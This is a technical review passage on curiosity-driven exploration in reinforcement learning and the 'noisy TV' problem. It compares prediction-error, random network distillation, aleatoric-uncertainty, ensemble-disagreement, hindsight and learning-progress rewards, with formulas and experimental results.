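Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Inq in the *AIXIjs* mazes. On 10-by-10 grids it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling, a method that picks one hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true. On 20-by-20 grids it matched BayesExp, and both beat Thompson sampling, which tended to pick a dispenser location beyond its planning range and then move at random. These experiments are little evidence of how Inq handles noise, because the dispenser was the only random element and, as they note, exploring a grid well only requires visiting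 new squares.

The resistance of BayesExp and Inq to noise depends on their model class. If the class contains deterministic sequences and is too large to run out, a source of random bits offers one bit of expected information gain at every step forever. That gain is always above BayesExp's falling threshold, so the agent starts one burst of exploration after another and never returns to seeking reward. With $\eta = 1$, the value that Cohen and colleagues used in their experiments, the gain also keeps the probability of each of Inq's expeditions at its cap. The caps add up to 1, so as the agent ages almost no probability is left for seeking reward.

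Neither design checks whether the information is useful. Given the printed list of random digits, BayesExp will keep reading instead of collecting reward, and it may spend most of its useful life reading before the list ends.

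## Curious game-playing agents and the television showing random images

The knowledge-seeking agents could keep track of their beliefs because their maze had at most a hundred squares. An agent that plays a video game from the screen sees thousands of pixels at each step, and nobody can list all the hypotheses it would need to weigh. It can still train a neural network to predict the next image. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues at Berkeley therefore returned to Schmidhuber's early idea of rewarding prediction errors. They cited his example of a television showing white noise. They knew of his remedy, learning progress, but thought nobody had a feasible way to compute it, so they kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the agent has to predict.

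### Filtering out what the agent cannot influence

Suppose an agent is watching leaves move in a breeze. It cannot predict where each leaf will be, so its error in predicting pixels stays high and it keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues wanted the agent to predict a summary of the image that includes only what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else.

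A network called the encoder learns to produce this summary. It turns each observation $s_t$ (four successive frames of the game) into 288 numbers, called its features $\phi(s_t)$. A second network, the inverse model, takes the features from before and after a step and predicts which action the agent took. Training adjusts both networks to improve this prediction. The leaves don't help predict whether the agent stepped forward or turned left, so training doesn't push the encoder to record them.

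A third network, the forward model, takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. Its error, multiplied by a positive scaling factor $\eta$, is the intrinsic reward:

$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

*Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, 2023) points out that the inverse model also prevents a degenerate solution. If the encoder were trained only to produce features that the forward model can easily predict, it could give every observation the same features. The forward model's predictions would then always be right, and the agent would never receive any reward.

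Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room map from the game *Doom*, where the agent received a single point for finding a vest about 270 steps away. They replaced 40% of the image with white noise. Their agent still got a perfect score. A version that predicted pixels did badly, although it had solved the same task without the noise.

They also compared their agent with VIME, which rewards an approximation to information gain. On the map without noise, VIME averaged 46% and their agent averaged 100%. The comparison is rough because VIME used a different learning algorithm, but the result helps explain why prediction error became popular despite its known weakness.

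### A button that changes the picture

The white noise in that test changed at every step, whatever the agent did. If the picture changes only when the agent presses a button, the filter stops working, because a new picture is then the best evidence that the agent pressed the button. The inverse model therefore needs to detect the change, which it can do only if the encoder gives different pictures different features. The forward model then has to predict the features of a randomly chosen picture.

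If the button picks one of two pictures at random, predicting the next picture is like predicting a fair coin flip, so the error never disappears, however often the agent presses the button. The agent controls when the picture changes but not which picture appears, and the module cannot keep information about the timing while discarding information about the picture.

### The television in the maze

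Pathak and several researchers at OpenAI then tested prediction-error curiosity on a much larger scale. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), they trained agents in 54 environments with no outside reward. Agents using features from an inverse model outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for agents using features from a network with fixed random weights.

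Some of this success may have come from unpredictable events that happened to accompany good play. In *Bowling*, the curious agent outplayed agents trained on the score. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* suggests that the agent was attracted to the scoreboard's hard-to-predict flashing after a strike. The entropy-seeking agents in the *AIXIjs* maze had a similar advantage.

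Burda and colleagues warned that in a random environment even an agent with a perfect model would seek out the steps with the most entropy. If the reward is squared error, the agent would actually seek the most variance in the features, so a screen that alternates between two very different pictures can give more reward than one that shows thirty similar pictures. They added that the error can also stay high when the outcome isn't random, because the learning algorithm is poor, the model class is too limited, or information is hidden from the agent.

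The researchers had not noticed the problem in their games, so they built a test for it. The agent started in the first room of a nine-room 3D maze and received 1 point for reaching the goal in the farthest room. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but typically learned to reach it every time when curiosity was added.

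Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-model features and random ones, but some agents did eventually learn to reach the goal consistently with enough training. The learning curves each average three runs, so they are better evidence of a large delay than of a permanent trap. Later accounts often leave out the recoveries and describe an agent that changes channels forever. The outside reward probably helped, since it gave an agent that stumbled on the goal something to weigh against the television, which an agent with no outside reward would have lacked.

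### Rewarding distance instead

Later in 2018, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues at Google and ETH Zürich proposed to stop rewarding prediction errors. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, they instead rewarded an agent for observations that take several steps to reach from anything it has already seen. Changing the channel takes one step, so it should earn no reward.

The agent keeps a memory of up to 200 observations, which it empties at the end of each episode. A network estimates, for any two observations, the probability that one lies within a few steps of the other (five, in the main experiments). It learns this from recordings of the agent's own movements, in which frames close together in time are examples of "near" and frames far apart are examples of "far". At each step the agent compares its current observation with everything in memory. The 90th percentile of the resulting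 scores is the similarity $C$, which Savinov and colleagues preferred to the maximum because one mistaken score could distort the maximum. The bonus is

$$b = \alpha(\beta - C)$$

They used $\alpha = 0.03$ and $\beta = 0.5$ in their randomly generated mazes. An observation with a similarity of 0.1 then gives the agent a bonus of 0.012, and one with a similarity of 0.9 gives a bonus of $-0.012$. The agent adds an observation to memory only if its bonus exceeds a threshold. Otherwise every observation would be one step from the last one stored, and none would count as new.

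*Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) gives another reason why the television should stop attracting the agent. If the television has a limited number of channels, the agent will eventually have all of them in memory, and their unpredictable order will no longer matter. This reason does not apply to static, which never repeats.

The mazes exposed a weakness in Pathak's module even without a television. The simulator gives the agent a gun that is useless for finding the goal, and the agent with Pathak's module learned to fire at the walls until it ran out of ammunition. According to Savinov and Lillicrap, the effect of a shot is predictable in theory but too hard for the agent's network to learn. When Savinov and colleagues removed the outside reward and scored agents by the area they covered, the agent with Pathak's module scored 72, compared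 with 191 for an agent with no curiosity and 475 for one with episodic curiosity. Without the gun, its score rose only to 87. It then stayed close to walls with varied textures, probably because a small movement there changes the view the most.

In the television tests, random images filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view. The table gives the average reward over 30 runs in mazes where the agent never starts in the same room as the goal and earns 10 points for each visit to the goal. All the agents used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and differed only in the bonus.

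| Bonus | No television | 3 pictures, changed by an action | 30 pictures, changed by an action | New static every step | New static on an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Pathak's module | 11.2 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Episodic curiosity, network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Episodic curiosity, network trained during play | 40.5 | 20.5 | 16.8 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
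| Floor area covered | 54.3 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

With each of these televisions, agents using Pathak's module did worse than agents without curiosity, even when the television showed static that changed at every step. The module should have filtered out that static because the agent could not influence it. The filter therefore seems less reliable than the *Doom* test suggested, at least in mazes that change from one episode to the next.

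Episodic curiosity did better than both, but it also lost between 36% and 70% of its reward. Not all of that loss is evidence that the television attracted the agent. The agent in the last row lost about a third of its reward, even though its bonus depends only on its position and watching the television could not have increased it. The television covers a quarter of the view, which may be enough to make the maze harder.

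The remaining loss was larger when the agent could change the picture itself. With the network trained during play, the reward was 26.0 when the static changed on its own and 12.5 when an action changed it. This may be because of how the network learns which frames are near each other. If the static changes at every step, it differs even between neighbouring frames, so the network learns to ignore it. If only one action out of ten changes it, an agent acting at random will leave it unchanged over five steps 59% of the time, but over 25 steps only 7% of the time. An unchanged picture is then good evidence that two frames are near each other, and the network may treat a new picture as a distant place. Changing the picture would then earn the bonus. This would also explain why thirty pictures did more harm than three, since with three the same picture soon comes back.

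### Predicting a fixed random network

That October, OpenAI's *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) also reported the problem in ordinary games. An Atari game is deterministic, so an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. To prevent this, researchers use "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent at the edge of a room then cannot predict whether its next move will take it into the next room. In the paper's experiments, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up going back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no curiosity averaged 2,497.

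Their solution was to give the agent a different prediction problem. Random network distillation uses two networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, and it turns an observation $x$ into a list of numbers. The predictor $\hat f$ trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers. The intrinsic reward is the predictor's error:

$$r^i = \big\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\big\|^2$$

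The numbers themselves mean nothing, but a network usually makes smaller errors on images like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates that the agent has seen few images like this one. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new examples of that digit fell as the number it had trained on rose.

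The argument for immunity to noise starts from four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in the answer, a predictor that lacks the information or capacity to give the answer, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first is a sign of novelty. The target network always gives the same output for the same image, which rules out randomness in the answer. A predictor with the same architecture as the target also has the capacity to match it. OpenAI concluded that these choices make the method "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

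The argument does work at the edge of a room. The predictor never has to forecast which room will appear, and its error is small for both because the agent has seen them many times. A television with thirty channels should become boring for the same reason.

The scores support this. Burda and colleagues changed only what the network had to predict. When it predicted the target's output for the current observation, the agent scored 8,152 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, well above the human average of 4,753. The agent scored 400 when the network predicted the target's output for the next observation. In *Private Eye* the scores were 8,666 and 33. In *Venture* they were close, at 1,859 and 1,712.

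Once the new agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often developed a fixation of its own and kept putting itself in danger, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that it does this because such moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in its experience.

### Static is always new

A deterministic target always gives the same output for the same input, but the input can still be random. At the resolution of Savinov's mazes, the television covers 42 by 42 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255. That allows $2^{42{,}336}$ different patterns of static, so the agent will never see the same one twice, and the predictor will never have trained on the current one.

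Whether the static keeps producing reward depends on how well the predictor generalises from old static to new. Burda and colleagues considered the opposite problem, that the predictor might learn to copy the target on every possible image, which would eliminate the reward even in rooms the agent had never entered. They argued that ordinary training does not generalise that far, as the experiment with digits showed. But the method needs this limit to recognise a new room, and the same limit can make it treat each new pattern of static as novel. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, later found that a noisy television can trap such an agent.

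In this report's terms, the error on a new pattern of static is uncertainty, not noise. The predictor has not yet learned how the target responds to that pattern, and training on it brings the predictor a little closer to the target. An agent in front of the screen therefore learns a little more at every step about how an arbitrary network responds to static. The target has a finite number of weights, so the agent can learn only so much about it, but reaching that limit may take longer than any training run.

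## Agents that learn how unpredictable each outcome is

Random network distillation avoids forecasting the next observation. Another approach keeps the forecast and has the network also predict how large its error will be. An agent that expects a large error from the television, and gets one, has no reason to keep watching. This second prediction serves the same purpose as the fair-coin hypothesis did for the Kullback–Leibler agent.

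### Subtracting the expected error

Mavor-Parker and colleagues call their version an aleatoric mapping agent. It uses a type of network that Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal had described for computer vision in 2017. From the current observation and the chosen action, the network predicts two numbers for each pixel of the next observation. One is a mean $\mu$, which is its forecast, and the other is a variance $\sigma^2$, which is the squared error it expects. Two output "heads" produce these numbers from shared lower layers. If the pixel turns out to have the value $s$, it adds the following to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

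$$L = \frac{(s-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \lambda \log \sigma^2$$

A larger predicted variance makes the first term smaller, so errors add less to the loss, but it makes the second term larger. The positive number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero shows that the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error divided by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the network should therefore learn to predict its average squared error exactly.

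The intrinsic reward is the actual squared error minus a multiple of the predicted variance, added up over the pixels $j$:

$$r^i = \sum_j \big[(s_j-\mu_j)^2 - \eta\,\sigma_j^2\big]$$

Suppose $\eta = 1$ and a television pixel is black (0) or white (1) at random. A trained network forecasts 0.5 with a variance of 0.25. The squared error is 0.25 whichever colour appears, so the reward is zero. A pixel on a door, by contrast, always turns white when the agent pushes the door. Early in training, the network might forecast 0.4 with a variance of 0.05, which gives a squared error of 0.36 and a reward of 0.31. As the network learns what the door does, its forecast approaches 1, and the error, variance and reward all approach zero.

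Individual rewards can be negative. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the right variance is 0.1875, so heads gives a reward of −0.125 and tails gives 0.375. Over many flips, these rewards average zero.

The subtraction only works once the network has learned the variance. If a new network predicts a value of 0.5 for the television pixel but a variance of only 0.05, the reward is 0.20, so the agent is at first attracted to the screen like any other curious agent.

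The second head, which predicts variance, also learns to predict more than noise. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, splits the expected squared error into three parts: noise, bias (the error that remains on average across possible sets of training data), and error that depends on which data the network happened to see. The paper argues that a curious agent should seek the third part, because more data reduces it. But the agent observes only the total error, so the variance head learns to predict any error that persists, including error that a better network could remove.

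### Tests with a button that makes noise

The simplest test uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network takes an image and predicts the next one. If the image is a 0, the next image is the same, and if it is a 1, the next is a random digit from 2 to 9. A network trained on squared error alone kept producing much larger rewards for the random pairs, while the aleatoric mapping network came to reward both kinds equally. When *Beyond Noisy-TVs* repeated this test, the aleatoric mapping network's rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero. Until then, the random pairs earned more, so an agent would have favoured them. The paper's own method took about 150 steps.

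Mavor-Parker and colleagues then tested agents in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, with four or six rooms joined by doors. One action did nothing except replace about half of the next observation with random numbers. The researchers measured exploration by counting the different states each agent visited. Without the noise, aleatoric mapping agents and prediction-error agents both explored more than an agent with no curiosity. The noise greatly reduced exploration by the prediction-error agents but barely affected the aleatoric mapping agents. Random network distillation did well without the noise and poorly with it. Ensemble disagreement, which rewards an agent for situations where several networks make different predictions, withstood the noise in this test.

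In tests on *Super Mario* and *Space Invaders*, the agents had no outside reward, and an extra action replaced the next frame with a random photograph. The aleatoric mapping agent did significantly better than every other method, including ensembles, random network distillation and Pathak's module. With uniformly random pixels instead of photographs in *Mario*, it was again the only one that did not fail badly, and the ensemble did considerably worse than it had with photographs. Without added noise, however, random network distillation and Pathak's module explored better than the aleatoric mapping agent, which predicts raw pixels.

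The agent's success also depended on two settings, $\eta$ and $\lambda$. In *Mario* and *Space Invaders* the researchers used $\eta = 2$, which subtracts the expected noise twice. A television whose noise level the agent predicts correctly then gives a negative average reward, so the agent is averse to noise rather than indifferent to it. Such an agent would also tend to avoid a useful room that contained static. The table shows how the results changed with $\lambda$. MiniGrid scores are numbers of new states, and *Mario* scores are the furthest distance reached.

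| $\lambda$ | Best predicted variance, relative to squared error | MiniGrid, no noise | MiniGrid, noise | *Mario*, no noise | *Mario*, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 100 | 92 | 598 | 641 |
| 1 | equal | 85 | 5 | 616 | 715 |
| 10 | one tenth | 44 | 3 | 1,092 | 451 |

In MiniGrid, the setting that should give an accurate variance left the agent trapped, and it reached 5 new states instead of 85. The agent escaped only with $\lambda = 0.1$, which pushes the network to overestimate its error tenfold. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also set negative rewards to zero in MiniGrid to compensate for overestimates. They explain that MiniGrid observations contain little detail, which makes the network less likely to predict variance. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the designer has to adjust the agent's estimate of noise to suit the environment.

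In *Mario* without noise, the agent got furthest when it subtracted least. This suggests the subtraction was also removing reward for things the agent could have learned. I consider this weak evidence, because each result is a single figure without an error margin and MiniGrid shows the opposite pattern.

The Atari game *Bank Heist* has built-in randomness. The player drives through mazes robbing banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves one maze and enters another, and dropped dynamite explodes at unpredictable times. An agent with Pathak's module gets stuck going in and out of mazes and dropping dynamite. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added a variance head to that module, and the resulting agent avoided the trap. Their pixel-predicting agent used a different strategy. It robbed no banks, so the police never chased it and it could drive around indefinitely. It explored well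 in two of its five runs, extremely well in two others, and stopped exploring in the remaining one.

### Asking several networks

Ensemble disagreement does without a variance head. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five networks to forecast the next observation. Each network started from different random weights and trained on its own random sample of the agent's experience. With $f_k$ for the forecast of network $k$ and $\bar f$ for the average forecast, the reward is

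$$r^i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\|f_k(x,a) - \bar f(x,a)\big\|^2$$

where $x$ is the current observation, $a$ is the action and $K$ is the number of networks. The actual next observation does not appear in the formula. This is a rough substitute for information gain, with each network serving as one hypothesis.

The networks' predictions differ for a place that none of them has trained on. For noise, their predictions should converge, because a network trained on squared error learns to predict the average outcome, which is the same for all of them. If the outcome has variance $\sigma^2$ and each network has trained on $n$ examples, their estimates of the average have a variance of roughly $\sigma^2/n$. For a fair coin, this is 0.025 after 10 flips and 0.0025 after 100.

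Pathak and colleagues found that this worked on the MNIST pairs, where the reward fell almost to zero for both kinds. The ensemble agent outperformed an agent rewarded for prediction error in the 3D maze with a television and remote control, and in Atari games with sticky actions. In the maze without the television, the two did about equally well. Because the reward doesn't depend on the real outcome, they could improve a robot arm's choices by direct calculation instead of trial and error. After 700 interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects on about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random movements.

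Why, then, did the ensemble fail in *Mario*? One reason is the number of pixels. An Atari-sized frame of 84 by 84 has 7,056 of them. If each is uniformly random between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12, and the disagreement over the whole frame is about $588/n$. After 100 examples the reward is still 5.9. A new object that covers 20 pixels can add at most 5, even if the networks disagree about it as much as possible. The agent may have to watch static for a long time before something new is worth more, and each step in front of the television also trains it to stay there. (Pathak and colleagues predicted features instead of pixels in their games, which changes the numbers but not the problem.)

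Another reason is that the $\sigma^2/n$ argument depends on the same situation recurring. When the agent presses the button repeatedly, the current frame is a random picture, so the networks must predict from an input that none of them has seen before. In effect, $n$ stays near zero, and the five networks may respond to the unfamiliar picture in different ways. Mavor-Parker and colleagues similarly suggest that ensembles stop estimating uncertainty well when the trap contains many new states. This fits the *Mario* results, since photographs come from a fixed collection and may recur, while random pixels never do.

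Researchers still use the method. *InDRiVE* (2025) rewards disagreement between small networks to gather training data for autonomous driving. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that rewards based on information gain fall to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain how its environment works. But a practical agent has to approximate its beliefs, for example with an ensemble, and that approximation failed in *Mario*.

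### Explaining the outcome afterwards

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) proposes rewarding an agent for what it cannot explain even in hindsight. It gives the example of someone who bets on a 6, never sees the die, and is told they lost. They could not have predicted the loss, but afterwards they can infer that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, which made the loss certain, so if they understand the game, they have nothing left to explain.

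Their construction treats each next observation $x'$ as an exact function of the current observation $x$, the action $a$ and a hidden variable $z$, which contains all the randomness. Any random environment can be described in this way, with a $z$ that is independent of the observation and the action. The agent never observes $z$, so a network called the generator guesses it after the event from $x$, $a$ and $x'$. A second network, the reconstructor $f$, then tries to reproduce $x'$ from $x$, $a$ and $z$. The reward is the average of

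$$\frac{1}{c}\big\|x' - f(x,a,z)\big\|^2 \;+\; \log \frac{p(z \mid x,a)}{p(z)}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Training makes this quantity as small as possible, while the agent looks for situations in which it is large.

With the first term alone, the generator could copy the whole outcome into $z$, so the reconstruction would always be perfect and nothing would earn a reward. The second term prevents this because it is positive on average when $z$ contains information that the agent could have had beforehand from $x$ and $a$.

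For a television with a remote control, $z$ can record which picture came up. The reconstructor then reproduces the picture, and the picture doesn't depend on what came before, so both terms are zero. If $z$ recorded that the door opened, it would be predictable from the push, which would raise the second term. The reconstructor therefore has to learn what pushing does, and the agent gets a reward until the reconstructor has learned it. Jarrett and colleagues proved that, if $c$ is small enough, the reward is at least the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real environment and the agent's model of it. If the networks can represent the environment exactly, the reward falls to zero at the best solution.

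They added this to BYOL-Explore, an existing curiosity method from DeepMind that predicts learned features of future observations, and first tested it in a small maze. The agent saw only the squares within two steps of it, had to get past four blocks, and received no outside reward. Without noise, both BYOL-Explore and the new agent got past all four blocks. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got beyond the first two, while the new agent still explored the whole maze. The new agent also explored the whole maze when a layer of random pixels covered a quarter of the frames. In the hardest version, the random pixels appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing. BYOL-Explore repeatedly chose to do nothing, and random network distillation also did badly, but the new agent explored as well as it had without noise.

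In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with sticky actions and no outside reward, the new agent found most of the rooms while BYOL-Explore made no progress. The two agents did equally well in the ordinary version, so the addition did no harm where there was little noise to remove. The new agent also scored far higher than BYOL-Explore in *Bank Heist*. Most of these experiments used only three runs per agent. The new agent usually did better across ten hard games too, but that test used only one run per agent.

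Sticky actions still reduced the new agent's score in *Montezuma's Revenge* by about 75%, although they reduced the number of rooms it found by only about 25%. Jarrett and colleagues point out that unreliable controls also make the game harder and make the player die more often. Changing the curiosity reward cannot remove that added difficulty.

The agent separated noise from everything else well but not perfectly. Reconstruction errors became very small without reaching zero, so $z$ missed some of the randomness. It also contained some information that it should not have, known as a leak. The agent cannot compute the second term exactly, so another network, the critic, estimates it by learning to tell the $z$ from a given step apart from the $z$ of other steps. On average, this estimate can be too low but not too high. If the critic misses a leak, the reconstructor receives part of the answer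 through $z$, and the agent loses reward for something it hasn't learned. Jarrett and colleagues note that a tiny leak could matter in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because the room number alone determines much of what appears on the screen. When they weakened the penalty for leaks in the ordinary game, the agent with no outside reward explored less.

### Mistaking the learnable for noise

The variance head can make the same mistake more easily. Suppose the network still forecasts 0.4 for the door pixel, but the variance head has learned to predict the resulting squared error of 0.36. The reward is then $0.36 - 0.36 = 0$, just as for the television. The agent has no reason to push the door again, although a few more pushes would teach it what the door does.

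How likely this is depends on which head learns faster, and the loss favours the wrong one. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained networks with the same loss, at $\lambda = 1$, to fit a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and very little noise. After 10 million updates, the networks had not fitted the whole curve. Networks trained with plain squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates.

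The cause is the division by $\sigma^2$. Each training example pulls the forecast towards the observed value with a strength proportional to the error divided by the predicted variance. Once the variance matches the squared error, this strength is 1 divided by the error, which is 2.5 for an error of 0.4 and 100 for an error of 0.01. The badly predicted example therefore pulls 40 times less than the other, whereas under plain squared error it would pull 40 times harder. As a result, the network improves where it is already accurate, while its errors elsewhere stay large and continue to look like noise. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same "rich-get-richer" pattern.

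Seitzer and colleagues saw this when they trained a network to predict how an object slides when an agent acts on it, a task that resembles what a curious agent has to learn. The network assigned high variance to a fraction of the examples and effectively ignored them. These were the most important examples because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions. The network's typical error on new data was 0.0192, compared with 0.0068 for a network trained on squared error alone.

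Those networks trained on a fixed set of data, so the examples they neglected stayed in it. A curious agent collects its own data. If it labels an event as noise, it loses the reward for returning to that event, so it gathers fewer of the examples that could correct the label.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* provides some evidence that an agent can mistake its own early errors for noise. It tested curious agents in MountainCar, a small control task in which the state is a car's position and speed, and measured the share of 100 regions of possible states that each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and produced a random observation. The noise reduced coverage from 91.2% to 61.0% for the ensemble, from 45.5% to 28.0% for random network distillation, and from 33.0% to 13.2% for the aleatoric mapping agent. Even with no noise to subtract, the aleatoric mapping agent explored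 little more than a third as much as the ensemble. It may have taken its early errors for noise, but poorly chosen settings could also explain the result, and the paper was promoting a competing method. An experiment that recorded the predicted variance of learnable events during exploration could distinguish the two explanations.

Seitzer and colleagues remedy this by multiplying each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, which training treats as a fixed number. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original loss, and $\beta = 1$ trains the forecast exactly as squared error would. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ usually worked best, and it reduced the error in the sliding task to 0.0064. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) discusses other remedies, such as training the forecast for a while before the variance, or preventing the variance head from influencing the shared layers.

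These remedies help the network learn from the examples it has, but they don't make an agent collect more. The variance head can still learn to match the error before the forecast improves, which reduces the reward to zero. Training the forecast first is also harder for an agent that keeps entering new places, since each place would need its own warm-up period.

Mistaking a hard-to-predict outcome for noise is sometimes useful. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys' movements are not random, but they are so hard to predict that an agent rewarded for prediction error could play with the keys indefinitely. The reward would stop if it depended on disagreement between networks and they all settled on the same average forecast, or if a variance head had learned to predict large errors. The same mistake would stop an agent from endlessly reading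 the printed list of random digits that keeps an information-gain agent reading. A network that has read many of the digits will forecast 4.5 for the next one with a variance of 8.25, which is right on average, so an aleatoric mapping agent with $\lambda$ and $\eta$ set to 1 expects no reward from reading on and stops.

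## Agents rewarded for getting better at prediction

An aleatoric mapping agent can mistake a door for noise if it has not yet learned to predict the door. Another approach rewards the agent when its prediction errors shrink. The agent then only has to detect whether its error is falling, not work out how much of the error is noise. When the agent watches static, its error never falls for long, so the reward doesn't last.

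### Schmidhuber's two designs

In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), Schmidhuber rewarded an agent whenever its world model, the network that predicts the next observation, was wrong. The model usually improves with practice, so a familiar situation brings less reward over time and the agent moves on. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he pointed out that such an agent would keep collecting reward from random outcomes, even though its model could not get better at predicting them. He also wanted the agent to learn the easy parts of its environment before the hard ones, which a reward for error does not encourage.

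His second design adds a confidence module, a network that learns to predict the size of the world model's error. Write $c_t$ for the module's estimate before it trains on the latest error, and $c'_t$ for its estimate in the same situation afterwards. The reward is the fall in the estimate:

$$r_t = c_t - c'_t$$

The agent maximises the discounted sum of these rewards. A rise in the estimate counts as a negative reward.

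Suppose the module is a simple table that moves each estimate halfway towards the latest error $e_t$. Then $c'_t = c_t + \tfrac12(e_t - c_t)$, and the reward is $\tfrac12(c_t - e_t)$. The agent earns something only when its error is smaller than the module expected. On a screen of random black (0) and white (1) pixels, the best forecast for each pixel is 0.5, and the error is 0.5 whichever colour appears. Once the module expects 0.5, every look at the screen earns zero. A learnable pattern whose error falls from 0.5 to 0.1 gives the following run:

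| Visit | Error | Estimate before | Estimate after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.288 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.288 | 0.194 | 0.094 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.194 | 0.147 | 0.047 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.147 | 0.123 | 0.023 |

The reward continues for a few visits after the error stops falling, while the module's estimate catches up, and then shrinks toward zero. The undiscounted rewards add up to 0.4, the total fall in the estimate, however often the agent returns.

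The agent's reward for watching static reaches zero only after the module has learned how large the error on static is. Before then, the agent receives a total reward of 0.5 if a new module's initial estimate of the error is 1, and -0.5 if the initial estimate is 0.

Schmidhuber tested the design in a two-dimensional world of 100 states. The world's responses to the agent were partly random and partly deterministic, and he measured the world model's error only on the deterministic ones. This error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where the model could improve. He did not report a comparison with his first design.

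He also proposed a version that tracks the world model's forecasts instead of its errors. Static raises a forecast about as often as it lowers it, so the average change is close to zero, while a learnable pattern keeps moving the forecast in the same direction. Another network predicts the average change, and the agent's reward is the size of that prediction. He later broadened the idea to compression progress, which rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of what it has observed.

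### Learning Progress Monitoring

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* applies the same principle to agents that see images, partly on the strength of evidence that people track their own learning progress. It first defines the noisy television problem formally, by splitting the next observation into two parts:

$$o_{t+1} = g(s_{t+1}, a_t) + n_t$$

The first part depends only on the environment's new state $s_{t+1}$ and the agent's action $a_t$. The second part, $n_t$, is noise unrelated to how the environment works. The problem arises when an intrinsic reward does not separate error caused by $n_t$ from error caused by ignorance of the environment. As the noise grows, it accounts for more of the error and so for more of the reward. The definition covers a television that is already on ("state noise") and one that the agent switches on by pressing a button ("action noise"). It excludes random changes to the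 environment itself, such as the relocating banks in *Bank Heist*, because that randomness is in $s_{t+1}$.

The paper's method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. A dynamics model forecasts the next observation and retrains at regular intervals. Its error $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the squared error averaged over the pixels. A second network, the error model, trains on a queue of recent errors from before the last update. From the current observation and action, it predicts the error $\hat\varepsilon^{\,\text{old}}_t$ that the previous version of the dynamics model would have made. The reward is the difference:

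$$r_t = \hat\varepsilon^{\,\text{old}}_t - \varepsilon_t$$

Apart from the logarithm, this reward has the same form as Schmidhuber's, with a table serving as the confidence module. On static, the old and new versions of the predictor do equally badly, so the reward averages zero once the error model has learned how large their errors are.

The logarithm makes the reward depend on proportional improvement. In the run above, the fall in error from 0.5 to 0.4 would give a reward of 0.45, and the fall from 0.2 to 0.1 would give 1.39. A further fall from 0.1 to 0.01 would give 4.6. Noise keeps the error on a random source above some minimum, which limits the reward an agent can get from it. Because a perfectly predictable source has no such minimum, an agent could in principle keep getting reward by improving forecasts that are already almost perfect, although in practice a network's errors stop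 shrinking.

### What the theorem covers

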